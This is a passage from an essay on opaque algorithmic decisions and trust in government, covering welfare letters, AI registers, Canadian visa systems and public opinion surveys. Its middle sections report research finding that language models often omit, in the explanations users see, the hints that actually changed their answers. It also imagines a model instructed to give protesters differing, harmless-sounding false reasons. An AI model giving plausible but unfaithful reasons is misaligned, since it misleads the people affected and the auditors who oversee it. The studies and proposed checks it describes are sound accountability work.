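The Court of Justice, the New York regulator and Kenya's data commissioner handled complaints against private firms, and none of them measured trust in government. Their findings therefore support a claim about decision trust and, less firmly, about trust in the lender. The nearest test is the American field experiment on task assignment, in which being turned down by an employer's algorithm had no detectable effect on workers' views of algorithms in public policy. If people respond to a rejected loan application in the same way, their grievance against the bank may not affect their opinion of the state.

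The state's part in a credit decision could still affect trust in government. The welfare office stopped Ruth's allowance by mistake, so she missed a card payment and received a low private credit score. She would have reason to blame the office for both the lost allowance and the score. People might also blame a government that let lenders harass borrowers for years before requiring lenders to hold a licence, or trust it more once it acted. These effects are plausible, but estimating them would require a survey that asks borrowers whom they hold responsible.

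Opaque credit scoring bears most directly on trust in government where the state is the lender. In November 2022 Kenya's president launched the Hustler Fund, a government programme that makes small loans by phone and sets each borrower's limit with an automated assessment. A Kenyan who gets an unexplained limit of 500 shillings from a private app can delete it and try another, but one who gets the same limit from the Hustler Fund has a complaint against a state programme that the president promoted.

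## What the findings mean for governments deploying advanced AI

The systems described so far mostly produce a score, a ranking or a match. Governments now also use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies. They also use AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so they can carry out tasks.

Ukraine added an AI agent to Diia, its public-services app, in May 2026. The agent could issue residence records and take payments for traffic fines, and the digital ministry counted 3 million users in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). South Korea plans to launch an AI service for the public on 15 December, with a chatbot for taxation and other government services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister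 says* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that American state governments use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits.

A wrong residence record is a nuisance that its owner will probably notice, but the stakes are higher when AI agents take over work that officials used to check. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department. Rojas said the department no longer had the staff to keep a person checking AI's work. He wanted agents to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal permissions and constant monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted people to stay involved. The staff shortage Rojas described resembles the dependency that Wuttke and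 colleagues warned about.

Some of the earlier evidence should apply to advanced AI. People who lose money will probably mind the loss more than the software behind it, and people who expect officials to treat them badly may still prefer a machine. But the experiments mostly compared decisions that came with reasons to decisions that didn't. A language model can give a reason for every decision, so those comparisons may be less relevant to it.

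### A reason for every letter

Suppose Ruth Haldane's welfare office replaces its scoring system with a language model that reads her whole file, recommends whether to investigate and writes the letter. The new letter explains that her declared rent changed twice in a year. She can ask questions online and gets a polite, detailed answer within seconds. The decision no longer feels opaque to her.

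Actual opacity may be as high as before. The model produced both the recommendation and the explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the recommendation. Perhaps a clerk once typed "probably fraud" into the claimant's file, and without that note the model would have let her claim through. The old letter made it obvious that she didn't know the reason, so she called the helpline, but the new one gives her no cause to call.

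In the German letter experiment, participants found automated letters much fairer when the letters gave reasons, even though they couldn't check whether the reasons were true. A government office could therefore gain trust by having a model write large numbers of plausible explanations, without becoming any more open.

Human officials also invent respectable reasons after the fact, but an appeals panel can question their colleagues, check how they treated similar cases and ask what happened that day. A panel that asks a language model why it flagged Ruth gets another fluent explanation, which may also be invented.

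The gain in trust might not last. A real claimant may deal with the same chatbot for years, compare letters with her neighbours and find that it gave two people contradictory reasons. Her trust might then fall below what it would have been without any explanation. Until then, the pattern that Wuttke and colleagues call failure by success becomes more likely, because a pleasant, talkative system seems easy to assess.

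### Testing whether the stated reasons are true

Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers accurately by giving it a known reason to change one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering.

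*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often AI models' reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. Across 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% among 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Young also reports earlier results from Chen and others (2025), who found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

When a "sycophancy" hint, which suggests that the user or an expert favours a certain answer, influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 53.9% of the time. For "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer, the rate was 35.5%. A welfare file contains many similar cues, such as a clerk's suspicion or the result of a previous check.

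Young's most important result for governments is that the hint appears far more often in a model's private reasoning than in the answers it gives users. Counting keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the visible answers. If those rates held in a welfare office and a stray note had changed 1,000 decisions, an auditor who could read the reasoning would find the note mentioned in about 875 of them, while only about 286 claimants would find it mentioned in their letters.

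In the experiments on trust, giving the affected person a reason generally mattered more than opening the system to outsiders. But when a language model is used, the letter explaining the decision to that person may be the least reliable account of it. Contrary to the usual advice on transparency, an office that wants people's trust to be justified therefore has to keep the reasoning and let independent auditors read it.

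The exact figures are uncertain. Counting keywords is crude, and Young found that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints are also unlike welfare claims, and companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

Even a model's private reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps much more. An unnecessary step can still be true, since an easy question may have several sufficient reasons, but a reader can't tell from the text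 which steps mattered.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which compares how important reasoning steps look with how much they matter, cites research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to get the answer right. That may apply to a complicated benefits calculation, but probably not to a quick judgement that someone seems suspicious.

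Offices can also check stated reasons without understanding how the model works internally. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor cited as decisive and see whether the model's answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. Ruth's office could run her claim again with no change in her rent. If the model still flagged her, the letter gave the wrong reason.

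Passing the test would show that the rent mattered, but other things might have mattered too. To check, the office would also have to vary details the letter left out, such as her address or the clerk's note. It could do this for a random sample of letters each month and publish how many failed. That would cost much less than explaining the whole model, and would give the public a figure they could use to hold the office accountable.

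### What might make such systems legitimate

The possibility of convincing but false reasons makes an older dispute about normative legitimacy more urgent. Some writers think good performance is enough to make a system legitimate. Their strongest argument is that insisting on explanations harms people. Suppose an opaque model wrongly flags 500 honest claimants a year, while a simple model that anyone can follow catches as many fraudsters but wrongly flags 2,000. Choosing the simple model would give everyone an explanation, but 1,500 more innocent people a year would lose six weeks' money. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who hold that administrative decisions need no intuitive link between a person's data and the result.

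Someone has to choose what counts as good performance for an algorithm. When the British government cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic, it used an algorithm to assign grades, partly to prevent grade inflation. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and the teachers' ranking of its pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. As Pamuk points out, the algorithm had proper legal authority and broke no discrimination law. People were furious because it put state schools at a disadvantage compared with private ones, and two senior officials lost their posts. A more accurate algorithm would not have settled whether holding down grades justified that disadvantage.

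A second group of writers, including the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, holds that the state owes an explanation to the people it judges. One argument is that people need explanations to plan their lives. A claimant who knows why the office stopped her rent support can correct the record, move or borrow, while one who doesn't know may lose it again next year. This argument requires the reason given to be true. A false reason is worse than none, because Ruth would spend her six weeks collecting rent agreements while the clerk's note stayed in her file. The European ruling that firms must explain the principles they actually applied rests on a similar idea, though a customer who receives a fluent letter has little way of knowing whether the firm has complied.

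Pamuk objects that even a true explanation can leave people more dependent on the state. The example is "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025 under which the State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revokes the visas of those it flags. Suppose the department told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. The explanation might be accurate and useful to others, but its main effect would be to stop foreign students from using those phrases. They would know how to satisfy the system but have no way to question whether it should exist.

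Publishing technical details leaves most citizens and many officials dependent on specialists, who often work for the company that sold the system. The usual methods explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Experts have to decide which features the simpler model should preserve, and most citizens and many officials can't judge those decisions. Pamuk's example is a tool that scores the risk to children reported to the authorities in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county published unusually full information and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers used this material to debate whether the tool was racially biased, but families who faced investigation had no public forum in which officials defended their choices.

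Pamuk therefore asks for a "system-level justification". Officials would have to defend in public what the system is for, how they trained and tested it, how they weighed one kind of mistake against another, and which groups gain or lose. Ruth's office would have to say how many innocent claimants it is willing to accuse to catch one fraudster, and why it searches for fraud among tenants. Anyone can argue about these answers without understanding a model's weights. The proposal suits language models well because it doesn't rely on a model's explanation of itself.

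Pamuk's approach also has weaknesses. The grading algorithm affected a whole year group on the same day, including students whose families knew how to complain. But benefit claimants receive their letters separately and have less influence, and other voters may approve of treating them harshly. The Australian government won an election while Robodebt was running. A public debate about the system's aims also wouldn't remove the clerk's note from Ruth's file. Pamuk accepts that the approach needs an attentive public and effective ways to punish officials, and doesn't reject giving individuals explanations. Relying on experts can also be tolerable if they are independent and disagree openly, as they did over Allegheny.

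The substitution theory suggests that a system nobody can explain may still be better than an official who takes bribes or discriminates. Some of the Chinese citizens who preferred an automated quarantine decision seem to have reasoned this way.

The objection to automation as a cure for abuse is that officials still control the system, as the red health codes in Zhengzhou showed. With a language model, one person could add a line to its instructions telling it to give each protester a different, harmless-sounding reason for its decision, and the protesters would have much more trouble discovering what they had in common. Officials also sometimes protect people from an automated system. Some researchers found that racial disparities in the Allegheny scores would have led to larger disparities in investigations if call staff had not distrusted the scores. The case for automation as a cure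 for abuse is therefore strongest where someone outside the office can see who changes the system's instructions.

### What Canada's register leaves out

Governments can let outsiders see more by publishing a register of the AI they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up early registers, and Canada published its first federal one in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian register in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

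About 86% of the systems are tools for government employees, such as those that summarise documents or search legal databases. About a fifth of the entries list personal information among the data used, and nearly a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. Most entries describe what the system can do and how much time it should save, but few explain how staff learn to use it, when an official may overrule it or how often it makes mistakes.

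The omissions matter most for systems that affect individuals. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool draws on 28 collections of personal information to flag travellers and goods as high risk. Its register entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, so a traveller who reads it can't tell whether a flag leads to an automatic search or only suggests one.

What appears in the register also depends on how AI is defined. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications for its officers, and lawyers have complained that it encourages generic refusals. The register lists no system by that name. The department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, not AI. That may be correct, but the distinction won't matter to an applicant who wants to know how software handled her documents before an officer saw them.

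Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", and that partial disclosure could support trust at first and erode it later. They studied the text of the entries but didn't survey citizens, so the effect on trust is a prediction. The small average effect of transparency on trust in government suggests that few people would notice a register either way. Its practical value is to journalists, lawyers and auditors, who could do more with it if each entry listed the decisions a system influences, its error rate, how often officials overrule it and where people can appeal.

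### An explainable system that applicants can't understand

The immigration department also runs a separate system that sorts applications for visitor visas from abroad. Unlike a fluent language model, it is built around a decision tree that experts can read. The department kept the tree partly for that reason when reviewers suggested trying more complex models. The system can approve some applicants' eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the system's analysis.

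*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's documents about this system with 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. The reviewers praised the system's transparency. The official impact assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a written explanation.

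Applicants on Reddit were meanwhile trying to work out the rules from one another's refusals. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The refusal letter gave his finances as a reason, though he reported having C$1,500 for the stop. "Is this not enough?" the applicant asked. Others asked whether an American visa would speed up their application, or whether they should apply without their children. People compared waiting times of 210, 270 and 390 days, and a pregnant woman wondered whether her parents would get visas before the birth.

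The sorting system probably caused little of this confusion directly, because the applicants were mostly puzzled by letters that officers had signed. The case shows that applicants can find a process very opaque even when the model it uses is readable. If a language model wrote the letters, applicants could feel well informed while experts couldn't establish the true reason for a decision.

The Reddit posts can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are. Only about 5% concerned visitor visas directly, deleted posts are missing, and people who get their visas quickly have less reason to post. The researchers didn't measure trust, but they noticed that people seldom disputed the legitimacy of a refusal and mostly asked how to do better next time. Applicants may have responded this way because they wanted the visa and had nowhere else to apply. Since they live abroad, a survey of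 Canadians would not capture any trust they lost in the Canadian government.

### Approval where people can't object

When a government controls information, high approval of its AI systems in polls is weak evidence of consent, because the polls would look much the same if people objected. Suppose 60 people in 100 would reject a system if they knew everything it did. Censorship keeps 45 of them from finding out, and 10 of the other 15 are afraid to criticise the state to an interviewer. Only five people then voice an objection, so the poll shows 95% approval.

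Someone consents to a system only if they know roughly what it does and can refuse without being punished. Some Chinese students supported social credit less after they read about a punished critic. Their earlier approval, however sincere, was not consent to that use of the system. Using a service doesn't show consent either if people can't opt out of it. This also applies to vulnerable groups in democracies. A foreign student in the United States who fears for her visa has a good reason not to tell a pollster what she thinks of an AI system that searches students' posts.

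People in an autocracy may also get their information about the state's AI from a language model that the state regulates. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. The survey ran between February and April 2025. On a five-point scale, participants rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and the American ChatGPT about equally competent (3.58 against 3.50), but they felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek (3.44 against 3.18), which included being willing to share their feelings and ideas with it.

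DeepSeek's advantage depended on people's trust in the Chinese government, particularly its handling of AI. Among people with high trust, DeepSeek led by 0.19 points on competence and 0.43 on emotional trust. Among those with low trust, it trailed by 0.02 on competence and led by 0.09 on emotional trust. Huang and colleagues think that people who can't examine a model judge it by the institutions behind it. If so, opacity may make people's opinion of a state's AI depend more on their opinion of the government, and it may not reduce trust in the AI where people already trust the state.

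Because each person rated both models, the result can't come just from some people giving high marks to everything. Cautious participants could still have produced it by praising both the government and the Chinese model, which is the safe answer. The participants were mostly young, and those willing to report using ChatGPT are unusual because people in mainland China generally need a workaround to reach it. "Low trust" here means about 2.9 out of 5, almost the middle of the scale, so the study provides little evidence about people who firmly distrust the government.

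Huang and colleagues also suggest that trusting users see the censorship in Chinese models as a protection. They didn't ask participants about censorship, so this is speculation. It's equally possible that users didn't notice the censorship, which would fit the concealment theory better.

### The rules people want

General trust in AI varies greatly between countries, as Gillespie and colleagues found, but it doesn't indicate how much control over AI people want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries on that question in December 2025. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, then chose between pairs of proposed rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

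| Country | Regime type in the study | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Who should make the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 5.59 | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | Liberal democracy | 5.54 | Governments | International |
| United States | Liberal democracy | 5.40 | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 5.30 | Governments | International |
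| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 5.28 | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Liberal democracy | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |

Regime type doesn't explain the ranking, since the highest and lowest averages both come from autocracies. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was so weak that it could be due to chance. It was also stronger among people who considered AI's effects on society unpredictable, the study's closest measure of perceived opacity.

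The Chinese answers again need careful reading because Chinese participants gave higher ratings to every proposal, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. Having participants choose between two proposals removes that problem, but some may still have considered national rules made by the government the safest choice. About 39% of the whole sample failed a demanding attention check, though leaving them out hardly changed the results.

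Trust in government made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. In contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulating AI. The studies differ in the countries they covered and the questions they asked, with the American one asking about slowing AI development and banning some systems. People may need to trust the government to want it to have such strong powers, but not to think that AI needs some rules.

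Neither survey asked whether governments should follow the same rules when they use AI themselves. The closest questions were about policing, where people preferred rules made by governments to rules made by technology firms, even though the police are part of the state. The answer options did not include the kind of body Ruth would need if her office's letters gave false reasons, such as a court, an independent auditor or an appeals panel with access to the model's reasoning.
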